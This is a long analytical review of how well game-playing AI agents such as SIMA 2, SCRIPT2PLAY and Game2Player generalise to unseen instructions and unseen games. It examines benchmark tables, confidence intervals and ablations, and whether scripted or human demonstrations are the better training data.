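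The ducks of other colours make this a good test, because an agent that responded only to the word "duck" would often have lifted the wrong one. Placing other orange objects nearby would test equally well whether the agent responded only to "orange". But the result covers only one combination of colour and object. The team argues that other combinations would probably work too. This is plausible for colours and objects but less certain for verbs, where the agent may need a new movement.

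The result also cannot be credited to cloning alone, because training in this experiment included rewards from a network that scored how closely the agent's behaviour resembled a person's.

The team also measured how much training on other instructions helps with a given kind of task. They separated out all the episodes whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place". An agent trained on an eighth of these episodes plus all the episodes with other instructions reached 60% of the performance of an agent trained on the full data, compared with 7% for an agent trained on the eighth alone. This is strong evidence that practice with other instructions makes a task easier to learn, but it is not a zero-shot result, because the agent still trained on thousands of words of instruction about placing things.

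*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) tested the team's next agent on an object absent from its training data, a drum, and on a new command, "clear", which meant removing everything from a surface such as a table. The agent could not handle either without further training. It needed less than 12 hours of human demonstrations to reach its final performance with the drum, and about one hour to clear surfaces almost as well as possible.

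For the orange duck, the 2020 agent only had to combine "orange" and "duck", which it had trained on separately. The 2021 agent had no examples that connected the word "drum" to an object or "clear" to an action, and it could not get those meanings by combining words it already knew.

### Held-out tasks in Minecraft

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test of new tasks in Minecraft, with 429 training tasks and 136 held-out tasks. Their main aim was to compare scripted demonstrations with human play, so they trained one policy on each, using the same pretrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the same settings. For each training task, they cut the larger set of demonstrations to roughly the size of the smaller one, which left about 8.7 hours from each source.

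The table shows the success rates on the held-out tasks after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The last column gives the difference in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval.

| Epoch | Scripted | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7% | 21.7% | 18.0 (11.6 to 24.0) |
| 2 | 47.5% | 35.2% | 12.3 (4.7 to 19.9) |
| 3 | 50.1% | 40.4% | 9.7 (2.1 to 17.9) |
| 4 | 52.6% | 37.0% | 15.6 (6.0 to 25.3) |
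| 5 | 53.3% | 35.1% | 18.3 (11.1 to 25.5) |

The intervals are for paired differences. Each time Liu and colleagues resampled the tasks, they used the same tasks for both policies, so an unusually easy or hard selection could not favour one policy. All five intervals exclude zero, but they are not five independent confirmations, because they come from five stages of one training run per source.

The paper concludes that scripted demonstrations improve generalisation. The policy trained on them did better than the human-trained policy on held-out tasks, but it also did better on training tasks, by about the same amount. At the fifth epoch, the scripted policy scored 63.8% on training tasks and 53.3% on held-out ones, while the human-trained policy scored 45.6% and 35.1%, so both dropped by 10.5 points. At each earlier epoch, the scripted policy had the larger drop. The evidence therefore supports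 the claim that scripted demonstrations produced a better Minecraft player, but not that its performance dropped less on unseen tasks.

The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the 13 held-out combat tasks, which make up a third of the average. At the fifth epoch, they account for about half of the 18.3-point difference. If every task counted equally, the difference would be about 14 points at the fifth epoch and only about 3 points at the third, when the human-trained policy was ahead on menu tasks.

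More human data helped with menus in particular. A policy trained on all 40.4 hours of human play for these tasks scored 45.9% on the held-out menu tasks, whereas the scripted policy never exceeded 35.1%. But the policy trained on 40.4 hours had an overall held-out average of 40.6%, almost the same as the best result with 8.7 hours of human play.

One possible reason for the scripted policy's lead is that its actions match the instructions more closely. The scripted teacher pursues the instructed goal from the first frame. The human clips last about five seconds and are labeled afterward with an event that occurs in them, such as the player obtaining an item. Like other hindsight labels, these may have little to do with what the player was trying to do in the first few seconds. A fairer comparison of people and scripts would use players who received the instruction before they started.

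The experiment also did not test the policies without instructions. If a test world has a zombie in front of the player, a policy that attacks any nearby creature can complete "kill a zombie" without understanding the instruction. Running both policies without instructions on the same 136 tasks would show how much of the 53.3% and 35.1% depends on language.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

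SIMA 1 used pretrained networks to process images but learned its language encoding from scratch. According to *SIMA 2*, this limited it to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. Like the 2021 agent with the drum, it had learned no meaning for words that no annotator had used.

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which already connects many words to each other and to images. It can therefore turn an unfamiliar instruction into a familiar one before it acts, so the gameplay training only had to teach it how to carry out the familiar one. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote in its internal reasoning that the target was the red house down the street, and then went there.

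The SIMA Team gives several other examples. SIMA 2 interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although its gameplay data was entirely in English. Following a single instruction, it went up to the second floor, turned left into a room with a tentacle and fetched a virtual-reality headset from the end of the hall.

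These instructions were not in SIMA 2's gameplay training, but Gemini's pretraining data certainly included tomatoes, emojis and French. The instructions therefore test whether knowledge from pretraining can still control the agent's actions after gameplay training. It may not, because training on actions can weaken a model's language abilities. The SIMA Team found it crucial to mix the gameplay data with some data of the kind originally used to train Gemini. SIMA 2's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests were still 8% to 20% lower than the original model's.

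An agent can also understand an instruction without being able to carry it out. Without gameplay training, the Gemini model underlying SIMA 2 succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. Both models could presumably have explained what "chop down a tree" means, but they could not reliably produce the mouse movements and key presses to do it.

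### From an example to a success rate

The SIMA Team presents the tomato, emoji and foreign-language cases as demonstrations. These cases show that SIMA 2 can follow such instructions at least sometimes, which is more than one would expect of SIMA 1. But the team gives no success rates for them, so a reader cannot tell how often SIMA 2 would succeed.

An agent standing near a tree in a survival game may well chop it down without any instruction, so the emojis could have had little effect. The ripe tomato example is better evidence, because the agent connects the phrase to the colour red in its written reasoning.

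To measure how often an agent follows unseen instructions, researchers would need to choose the instructions before running it, so that they could not select only the ones that worked. They would also need to search the training text for similar phrases. Gemini wrote some of the instructions and reasoning in SIMA 2's training data, so a phrase that no human annotator used could still appear there.

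Each unusual instruction should then be paired with a plain equivalent, such as "go to the red house", and tested from the same start state. The street should contain houses of several colours, and stopping at the wrong one should count as a failure. The researchers could run the agent several times with each version and several times with no instruction.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs with the plain instruction, 60% with the unusual one and 30% with none. The plain instruction raises success by 50 percentage points and the unusual one by 30, so the agent keeps three fifths of the benefit when the wording changes. If it succeeded in only 35% of runs with the plain instruction, we could learn little from the test about whether it understands the reference to tomatoes, because it could hardly find the red house even with the plain instruction.

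The same design works for other languages. A test could translate one set of instructions into French, German and Mandarin, then run the original and the translations from the same saved positions to measure how much performance the agent loses in each language. The set should include instructions that go against the obvious action in the scene, such as walking past a tree instead of chopping it down.

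## Playing games that were not in the training data

An unseen game can change the controls, the menus and the look of the world all at once, while a new instruction in a familiar game changes none of them. An agent that understands "open the map" may therefore still press the wrong key in an unseen game. Developers have tested agents on unseen games in ways that range from leaving a single game out of training to running one model on 50 browser games. They also score the runs differently, so the results can't be ranked together.

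### Leaving out one game at a time

Abi Raad and colleagues tested the first SIMA agent by training additional versions of it, each on every environment except one. They ran each version in the environment left out of its training and compared it with a specialist trained only on that environment and with the version of SIMA without language, which had trained on all the environments.

The agent without language has trained on the test game, so it has learned what players usually do there and which keys they press, but it can't tell which task it is supposed to do. The agent that was not trained on the game can use the instruction but has to guess how the game works. It almost always did better than the agent without language, which suggests that training with instructions in other games helped more than training in the test game without them. In some environments it matched or exceeded the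 specialist. *Goat Simulator 3* is the clearest test, because SIMA's image encoders had not trained on that game either.

This test is well designed because the same team trained all the agents and every agent had the same tasks. But the comparison with specialists shows only relative performance, and SIMA 1's results were much less favourable in a later test on other games.

### SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in *ASKA* and Minecraft

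*SIMA 2* compares the two generations of the agent in two games that neither had trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and Minecraft. The 50 Minecraft tasks come from an existing benchmark, MineDojo, and involve fighting, harvesting materials and making increasingly advanced items. Each task has 15 starting configurations. Programs judged the runs in both games.

In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed two of the 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26, including harvesting coal, cobblestone and logs, and fighting zombies, skeletons and spiders.

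A count of 26 tasks out of 50 is compatible with very different success rates. If SIMA 2 completed each of the 26 from all 15 starting configurations and every task counts equally, its success rate would be 52%. If it completed each of them only once, the rate would be 26 out of 750, or 3.5%. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 54% chance of completing any given task at least once in 15 attempts, so on average it would complete about 27 of the 50.

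The paper shows the success rates in a bar chart and describes SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 as over 10% in each game. If this means percentage points, SIMA 2 succeeded in between 10% and 52% of its Minecraft runs. SIMA 1 cannot have exceeded 4%, since it never completed 48 of the 50 tasks. People playing Minecraft for the first time succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the tasks, so SIMA 2's possible range extends from below a beginner's rate to far above it.

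SIMA 1 did so badly here after nearly matching specialists in the earlier test partly because the scoring was different. Nobody trained a specialist for *ASKA*, so a low success rate can't look better by comparison with a weak specialist's. The SIMA Team had also made its automatic tests in commercial games stricter by then. The team suspects that two causes of the failure in Minecraft were its blocky graphics, which look unlike anything in SIMA 1's training data, and the knowledge of the game that many of the tasks require.

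"Go to the campfire" was a typical instruction in SIMA 1's training, but the agent had trouble recognising the campfire in *ASKA*, which looks different. SIMA 2 looked around until a campfire came into view in the distance, wrote that this might be one, walked over and reported that it had found it. It also navigated unfamiliar menus by reading the text on the buttons.

The comparison is good evidence that SIMA 2 is better in unseen games, but it does not show which change made it better. SIMA 2 used Gemini and reinforcement learning, and it also had an additional training game, *Space Engineers*.

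### *The Gunk* and generated worlds

The SIMA Team also tried SIMA 2 in *The Gunk*, a story-driven game about cleaning up a polluted planet with a handheld suction device. Following step-by-step instructions from a person, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, up to a checkpoint called "Campsite", where the team stopped. On the way it scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of gunk. When the game displayed the words "absorb" and "hold", SIMA 2 worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

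No earlier game in its training had this device, so the agent was doing something new. But the person decided what to do next and could give another instruction after a failure, so the agent didn't have to do most of the planning. The demonstration also has no success rate and no other agent for comparison. A tester could make it more informative by writing all the instructions in advance, giving SIMA 1 the same list, and counting how many each agent completed without help.

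The team also tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic streets and landscapes created with Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. SIMA 2 walked to particular points of interest in them. These were also demonstrations, but the team reported scores for a further experiment. SIMA 2 first practised by itself on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, while Gemini scored its attempts. The team then tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

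The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100, and on most of the natural ones, where it had not practised. This suggests that it had learned more than the layout of a few streets. However, Genie 3 generated all the worlds, the controls stayed the same, and most tasks consisted of finding something and walking to it. These tasks can therefore test whether the agent can still navigate when the scenery changes, but they do not require it to learn new rules. The scores also come from the same kind of judge that provided the training signal.

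### Game-TARS and SCRIPT2PLAY in Doom

*Game-TARS* tests its agent on unseen 3D web games, Doom and 3D simulators. In the web games, the team describes the agent's generality as close to that of first-time human players. The Doom results are easier to examine because Liu and colleagues list them for each map, alongside results for SCRIPT2PLAY and several commercial models.

ViZDoom, the research version of Doom, gives the player a numerical reward. The table shows the average reward on four maps. Liu and colleagues ran SCRIPT2PLAY 50 times on each map. They took the Game-TARS results from its developers, and the commercial models' results from a paper on another agent, GameWAM. None of the agents in the table trained on ViZDoom.

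| Agent | Mean | Battle 1 | Battle 2 | Defend Line | Defend Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS (MoE-mini) | 14.54 | 18.87 | 10.04 | 15.24 | 14.00 |
| SCRIPT2PLAY | 12.92 | 17.00 | 4.08 | 22.94 | 7.66 |
| GPT-5 | 11.32 | 12.59 | 8.99 | 10.24 | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.52 | 7.51 | 10.04 | 15.24 | 5.27 |
| o4-mini | 9.06 | 7.85 | 6.74 | 10.24 | 11.39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.67 | 7.34 | 7.52 | 10.24 | 5.56 |

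SCRIPT2PLAY's mean score depends heavily on Defend Line. On that map, it nearly matched GameWAM, which scored 23.52 after training on expert play from these maps. Over the other three maps, SCRIPT2PLAY averaged 9.6, compared with 14.3 for Game-TARS and 11.7 for GPT-5. On Battle 2, it had the lowest score in the table.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the policy's lack of memory. In the Battle maps, the player has to search for health and ammunition, but the instruction mentions only killing enemies. SCRIPT2PLAY acts on a single frame, so it has no record of where it has already looked or where it saw supplies. The same limitation could explain its score of only 7.66 on Defend Center, where enemies also approach from outside the current view. It scored this low even though one of its training games was called "Center defense".

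The table has no score for random play, so it doesn't show how much reward an agent gets for doing nothing useful. Some of the scores are also suspiciously identical: three commercial models all score 10.24 on Defend Line, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same score as Game-TARS on both Defend Line and Battle 2. Averages over many runs of a shooting game should rarely match to two decimal places, let alone this often. A copying error somewhere between the three papers could explain the matches. Such an error would not affect SCRIPT2PLAY's own scores, but the possibility makes the ranking of the others less certain.

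### Five games in Unreal Engine

The widest published comparison of trained game policies in unseen 3D games uses Lin and colleagues' OmniGameArena benchmark, whose twelve games they built for the purpose. When they showed screenshots to a model such as Gemini, it recognised none of the games, although it could describe the rules of half of them.

The table gives the normalised scores on the five games that Liu and colleagues selected. Each score is an average over five runs.

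| Agent | Who ran it | Mean | Obstacle-Run3D | Last-Stand | Monster-Shoot | Scene-Escape | Cue-Chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIPT2PLAY | Liu and colleagues | 0.640 | 0.374 | 0.436 | 0.972 | 0.420 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Lin and colleagues | 0.473 | 0.165 | 0.230 | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.5 | Lin and colleagues | 0.463 | 0.133 | 0.416 | 0.464 | 0.720 | 0.580 |
| GameScaling-9B-S3 | Liu and colleagues | 0.361 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.780 | 0.520 | 0.340 |
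| NitroGen | Lin and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| Open-P2P | Lin and colleagues | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

A desire to make SCRIPT2PLAY look good cannot explain the low scores of NitroGen and Open-P2P in this comparison. SCRIPT2PLAY's developers published the comparison, but they did not run these two agents themselves. The scores are identical to those that Lin and colleagues published five months earlier, in June 2026, when they had no SCRIPT2PLAY to compare the agents with.

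The developers did run GameScaling, a family of models that another team trained on up to 1,600 hours of human play. This matters more for the ranking because GameScaling-9B-S3 is the best of the other trained policies. Of the smaller versions, the one with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 0.168 and the one with 2 billion averaged 0.135.

SCRIPT2PLAY led in four of the five games. Its lead was tiny in LastStand but large in MonsterShoot and CueChase. It lost clearly in SceneEscape, where the player has to complete tasks set by characters in the game. Both commercial models in the table and several others did better there, which suggests that aiming and moving well in an unfamiliar engine do not replace reasoning about what to do.

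The commercial models that Lin and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also not the latest ones. Liu and colleagues list scores for newer models on Minecraft, a game SCRIPT2PLAY had trained on. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 82.7% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol in 74.3%, compared with 69.6% for SCRIPT2PLAY and 68.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. They give no scores for these models on the Unreal games. A small trained policy outscored the commercial models of spring 2026, but it may not have outscored those available when the paper appeared.

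Pausing the game, by contrast, favors the commercial models, because it hides how slow they are. Lin and colleagues also ran four commercial models with their computing time added back to the game clock, so that each action arrived late. GPT-5.5, which needed about 16 seconds per decision, saw its MonsterShoot score fall from 0.464 to 0.056.

### What counts as doing nothing in LastStand

In LastStand, the player stands on a platform whose tiles turn red and then fall away. A player who stands still could easily survive longer than one who presses random keys and walks off the edge.

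Lin and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had four commercial models play ten rounds of five runs each, and after each round the same model rewrote a short page of advice for its next attempts. Three of the four ended up advising themselves to move as little as possible. For Claude Opus 4.6, the advice on its best page was to remain completely still unless the tile under its feet had turned red. Its average rose from 0.147 without advice to 0.788 in its best round, and the other three models exceeded 0.9.

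The models had practised in the game, so these scores are not zero-shot, and picking the best of ten rounds exaggerates the improvement. The scores still help in interpreting the first-attempt results. SCRIPT2PLAY's 0.436 is well above random play, but nobody reports what a player who presses no keys would score. Liu and colleagues already use an idle player to check their training games, so running one in LastStand would take little extra work.

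Much of the advice worked only in the version of the game where the models had practised, so improvement there was a poor guide to performance under slightly different rules. When Lin and colleagues changed the rules so that several connected tiles fell at once, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76% lower with its best advice than with none. GPT-5.5's advice, to move briefly and then check again, raised the score by 79% under the new rules.

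### Do 40,000 hours of human play fail to transfer?

NitroGen, trained on 40,000 hours of human play, averaged 0.064, while SCRIPT2PLAY, trained on 150.3 hours of scripted play, averaged 0.640. A reader could easily conclude that scripted play transfers to new games and that human play does not, in any amount.

NitroGen and Open-P2P have very low scores. In the three games for which Liu and colleagues list random scores, NitroGen averages 0.060 and Open-P2P 0.029, compared with 0.032 for random play. Neither agent showed much ability to play these games without further training.

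NitroGen takes no instructions, but this can explain only part of its poor results. It clearly matters in some games, such as CueChase, where an agent that has never been given the goal has little reason to look for hidden triggers. But NitroGen also did badly where the right action is obvious. It covered only 6.5% of the obstacle course, where it needed to run forward, and did only 1.4% of the possible damage when it had a gun and a monster to shoot.

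NitroGen's gamepad output is a weaker explanation for its poor results, because OmniGameArena accepts gamepads as well as a keyboard and mouse, and Lin and colleagues connected each specialised policy through its native interface. However, they describe NitroGen as outputting 18 actions at a time with 21 numbers each, while the original paper gives 16 actions with 20 numbers each. This difference is unexplained. They may have used a later release, or it may be an error in the text. If the numbers were sent to the wrong buttons, the agent would play badly whatever it had learned. Running the same setup in a game that NitroGen is known to play well could rule this out.

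The two papers also give different accounts of timing. Liu and colleagues label the whole table "time-paused", but Lin and colleagues write that NitroGen and Open-P2P ran with the real-time protocols from their original papers. If the game kept running while these two agents computed, they had a small disadvantage. Both are much faster than a commercial model, so this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in scores.

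The results also conflict little with the developers' own claims, neither of which implies a good score on a first attempt in five new Unreal games. Magne and colleagues claim that pretraining improves success rates in an unseen game by up to 52% relative to training from scratch, but this is after fine-tuning on recordings of that game. Yue and colleagues claim that Open-P2P is highly competent at simple games that need little planning, and they tested it in games from its training data.

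Lin and colleagues conclude that their games lie far outside the training distribution of policies "optimized for narrow single-game" play. This description does not fit NitroGen, which trained on more than 1,000 games. If anything, that breadth makes its failure more surprising, and a narrow choice of training games cannot explain it.

Two other results in the SCRIPT2PLAY paper suggest that the source of the data is not the deciding factor. GameScaling-9B-S3 trained on human play and reached 0.780 in MonsterShoot and 0.520 in SceneEscape, so human play can be part of a training method that works in these games. Another version of SCRIPT2PLAY, trained solely on scripted Minecraft play (26.9 hours), averaged 0.028, less than NitroGen.

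Liu and colleagues compared this Minecraft version, trained on scripted data, with OpenHA, a policy trained on roughly 145 hours of human play in Minecraft. Both started from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Minecraft, the scripted version had a success rate of 45.9%, compared with 31.5% for OpenHA. This advantage almost disappeared in the new Unreal games, where the scripted version scored 0.028 and OpenHA scored 0.023. In LastStand, both scored below random play.

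The better SCRIPT2PLAY model has a newer base model than the Minecraft version and also trained on the 41 Roblox games. The policies in the team's ablation had the newer base model too, but they scored near random when the relevant Roblox games were missing from training. Most plausibly, practice in the required skills made the difference, and more hours of training are a poor substitute for it.

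To compare human and scripted data directly, researchers could have people play the 41 Roblox games with the same instructions, train the same model separately on each set of recordings, and run both versions in Unreal. Roblox has the games and the training code, so the main cost would be paying the players. Using the two Minecraft policies that Liu and colleagues trained on 8.7 hours each would be cheaper but probably uninformative, because both would likely score close to zero.

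### Fifty browser games

A newer test covers far more games. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to adapt 568 existing web games so that a program could read their internal state and score each task. They set aside 50 games, with 287 tasks, as a benchmark called PlayerBench and used the other 518 for training.

The training data consists of 307 hours of play by two kinds of automated player. One is a program, written separately for each game, that reads object positions and acts in real time, much like SCRIPT2PLAY's teachers. The other is a vision-language model that sees only the screen and writes a short reason for each action. The team trained Qwen3.5 models to imitate both, and gave more weight to actions that came just before progress in the game.

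Each model attempts each PlayerBench task once, with at most 100 steps, and the game pauses while the model decides what to do. The main measure is progress, a score from 0% to 100% that reflects the furthest point reached in the task. Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games built by another team, none of which were in the training data.

| Player | PlayerBench: progress | PlayerBench: success | GameWorld: progress |
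|---|---|---|---|
| People playing for the first time | 69.4% | 51.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9% | 38.3% | 65.5% |
| Game2Player-9B | 31.2% | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| Player-1-9B | 19.0% | 7.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without game training | 14.3% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| GameScaling-9B-S3 | 9.6% | 3.1% | 23.6% |

Player-1's result on GameWorld comes from its own developers, who allowed 400 steps and three attempts per task. The 15 human players on PlayerBench played in real time, so they had less time to think than the models.

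Training more than doubled the 9B model's progress in unseen games. The comparison with plain Qwen3.5-9B is the most useful in the table because both models have the same starting point and played under the same conditions. The trained model's 23-point gain on GameWorld is especially valuable because those games did not come from the same websites as the training games or go through the same preparation. PlayerBench's games did, although they are also new to the model.

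General-purpose commercial models did much better on PlayerBench than any of the trained game models, even though, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, they had no similar training on web games. They are presumably far larger. A strong general model may also need less practice with the controls when the game waits for each decision.

On the Unreal benchmark, GameScaling-9B-S3 was the best trained policy after SCRIPT2PLAY and scored far above Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model without game training, which averaged 0.106. In the browser games, however, it did worse than a model of its own size without game training. In both cases the developers of a competing system ran it, and Jiang and colleagues had to adapt its interface to their games, which may have hurt its performance. But many web games also depend on clicking and dragging in two dimensions, and an agent trained for 3D worlds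 could well be worse at this than the model it started from. Whatever the reason, a claim that GameScaling "transfers to unseen games" would be true of the Unreal benchmark but not of the browser games.

Jiang and colleagues did not test SCRIPT2PLAY. Its scores on all three of its benchmarks come from its own developers, so an independent run on PlayerBench or GameWorld would be a good check. A low score would not be surprising, because SCRIPT2PLAY's training included only 3.7 hours of Roblox games about operating menus, though it also included practice with crafting menus in Minecraft.

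Much of Game2Player's gain also depends on letting the model write out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, Game2Player-9B made 33.9% progress on GameWorld and plain Qwen3.5-9B made 28.7%, a difference of about 5 points. With reasoning on, the difference was 23 points. Reasoning helped the untrained model by 1.3 points, so the training seems to have made the model's reasoning useful for play. Reasoning mattered less on PlayerBench, where the trained model led by 12 points without it and 17 points with it.

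The game was paused while the model reasoned, so the model could use up to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) per step. In a game that kept running, it would have to reason much less or not at all, so the figures without reasoning would better indicate how it might play.

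## What carries over to a new game, and where it comes from

When an agent succeeds in a game it has never played, its pretrained model may already have been able to recognise objects such as campfires, or the agent may have practised a similar skill in another game. If developers fine-tune the agent on the new game first, that data may also contribute. The agent's score doesn't show how much each source contributed, so to measure the effect of one, researchers have to change it and keep the others the same.

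### The pretrained model without game training

Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model SIMA 2 was built from, succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%. SIMA 2 came close to experienced players on the same tasks. *SIMA 2* concludes that large-scale pretraining on language and images does not produce skilled play, so developers have to train for it.

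Although the SIMA Team worked on the prompts, part of the models' failure may come from the interface rather than the games. A model that knows where the tree is but writes the mouse command incorrectly fails the task, just as a model that can't find the tree does. Some tasks also have time limits of only a few seconds, so if the games kept running while the models responded, slow responses alone could explain many failures.

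Later general-purpose models have done much better on other tests, so the earlier 3.2% and 7.0% are no longer a good guide to what such a model can do in a game. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.473 on the five Unreal games, and Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 82.7% of the Minecraft tasks used by Liu and colleagues. Outsiders don't know how much gameplay or computer use these models were trained on, so they can't attribute the scores to text and images alone.

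A pretrained model can also contribute a lot to the finished agent even if it scores low without gameplay training. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4% of runs before gameplay training and 60% after it, while the same network starting from random weights reaches 20% with the same gameplay training. Gameplay training then adds 56 percentage points to the pretrained model, and pretraining adds 40 points to the trained agent. These gains add up to 96 points, well above the final 60%, because each kind of training is useful mainly in combination with the other. There is therefore no sensible way to divide the 60% between them.

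The SIMA Team reports scores from before and after gameplay training but did not train a version from random weights. SIMA 1, which learned its language encoding from scratch, is the closest substitute, but it differs from SIMA 2 in several other ways.

In SCRIPT2PLAY, at least part of the policy's visual ability must come from pretraining, because Liu and colleagues froze the image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model during gameplay training. If the policy can tell a monster from a wall in Unreal, it does so with visual features that training on Roblox games did not change. The rest of the network did change, and we can't tell how much its pretraining matters without a version trained from random weights for comparison.

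### Different training for the same pretrained model

Liu and colleagues compared the Minecraft-only version of SCRIPT2PLAY with OpenHA and a third policy, HiSTEVE, that started from the same pretrained model. The table gives Minecraft success rates and the mean normalised score in the five Unreal games.

| Policy | Minecraft training | Exploring and handling objects | Menus | Combat | Minecraft average | Unreal mean |
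|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHA | Human play, about 145 h | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 31.5% | 0.023 |
| HiSTEVE | Human play, about 200 h, and reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 27.2% | 39.0% | 37.4% | Not tested |
| SCRIPT2PLAY, Minecraft only | Scripted play, 26.9 h | 49.7% | 39.0% | 49.0% | 45.9% | 0.028 |

OpenHA and SCRIPT2PLAY use the same pretrained model, so it can't explain the 14-point difference between them in Minecraft. But the policies differ in both training procedure and data, so the comparison doesn't show that scripted play caused the difference. The figure of 145 hours for OpenHA's training data is also a rough estimate. Liu and colleagues calculated it from the 3.62 billion tokens OpenHA processed in training, assuming 350 tokens per frame. If the policy saw some recordings more than once, it had fewer hours of distinct play.

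Neither a pretrained vision-language model nor a fair amount of skill in Minecraft was enough to play the Unreal games, where scores were near zero. SCRIPT2PLAY's extra skill may still have helped there. A policy's aim could improve but remain too poor to hit any monsters, and its score would not rise.

### Which skills carry over from Roblox to Unreal

The best evidence about shared skills comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied the training games and kept the pretrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same. They used three groups of Roblox games:

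- combat, with five games such as "Monster arena" and "Maze battle" (20.5 hours)
- traversal, with five games such as "Sky course" and "Laser bridge" (12.3 hours)
- dodging, with "Falling tiles", "Deck watch" and "Blocking arena" (15.8 hours)

They trained seven policies, one for each combination of these groups, for 3,000 steps each without Minecraft data. Each policy then played three Unreal games ten times. MonsterShoot tests combat, ObstacleRun3D tests traversal and LastStand tests dodging. The table shows the normalised scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

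| Training data | ObstacleRun3D | MonsterShoot | LastStand | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.066 (0.064–0.069) | 0.722 (0.468–0.976) | 0.108 (0.079–0.138) | 0.299 |
| Traversal | 0.215 (0.134–0.295) | 0.000 | 0.139 (0.088–0.190) | 0.118 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 (0.588–0.900) | 0.248 |
| Combat + traversal | 0.370 (0.259–0.481) | 0.985 (0.956–1.000) | 0.118 (0.109–0.126) | 0.491 |
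| Combat + dodging | 0.014 (0.005–0.023) | 0.991 (0.979–1.000) | 0.812 (0.663–0.961) | 0.606 |
| Traversal + dodging | 0.233 (0.126–0.341) | 0.000 | 0.427 (0.354–0.499) | 0.220 |
| All three | 0.288 (0.170–0.407) | 0.969 (0.948–0.990) | 0.428 (0.390–0.467) | 0.562 |
| Random play | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.032 |

Policies trained without combat data did no damage in MonsterShoot, while those trained with it scored 0.92 on average. Traversal data raised the average in ObstacleRun3D from 0.03 to 0.28, and dodging data raised the average in LastStand from 0.12 to 0.60. Since all seven policies started from the same pretrained model, the differences must come from the Roblox games in their training mixes or from chance, and the largest are far too big to plausibly be due to chance. However, the intervals cover only the variation between runs of one trained policy, and training on the same mix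 again could give a somewhat different policy.

The policies that scored 0.000 in MonsterShoot did slightly worse than random play, which occasionally fires the gun. They had probably learned never to shoot. In ObstacleRun3D, the combat policy's interval is so narrow that all ten runs must have ended at nearly the same place, about 6.6% of the way along the course, presumably at the first obstacle that requires a jump. NitroGen averaged 0.065 in this game, so it may have got stuck at the same point.

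Skills carried over only when the training included something very similar to the test. One of the three dodging games, for example, is called "Falling tiles", and falling tiles are the main danger in LastStand. A policy that copes with them in Unreal after practising in Roblox has adapted to new graphics and physics, but perhaps not to a new kind of challenge. The experiment is strong evidence that a skill can move from one engine to another, but much weaker evidence that practising one skill helps with a different one.

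MonsterShoot is the one possible case of such help. Combat data alone gave a score of 0.722, and adding either of the other groups raised it to almost 1, even though the policies with mixed data had less combat practice. Each policy trained on the equivalent of about 54 hours of play, counting repeats, so the combat-only policy went through its 20.5 hours more than two and a half times. The policy with all three groups did not get through the combat data even once. Practice in moving around may have helped it reach the monsters, or the combat-only policy may have overfitted. The difference could also be due to chance, because the combat-only policy's interval extends to 0.976.

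### When one skill gets in the way of another

Traversal data had the opposite effect in LastStand. Adding it to dodging data lowered the score from 0.744 to 0.427, and adding it to combat and dodging data lowered the score from 0.812 to 0.428. Liu and colleagues explain that the policies with traversal data keep moving forward and fall sooner.

The forward-running habit explains the drop in score much better than less practice in dodging does. Each group of games gets an equal share of the training, so adding combat data also halves the share of dodging data, but the score did not fall in that case.

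Every policy receives an instruction, so in principle it could run forward only when told to. Its behaviour in LastStand suggests that a habit of running forward influenced its actions more than the instruction did. Researchers could check this by giving the same policy several instructions from the same LastStand start state and seeing whether it ever stays put.

The dodging policy may have its own habit of hardly moving, since it covered no distance in ObstacleRun3D and did no damage in MonsterShoot. Standing still can work well in LastStand, so some of the policy's 0.744 there could come from staying in place rather than dodging.

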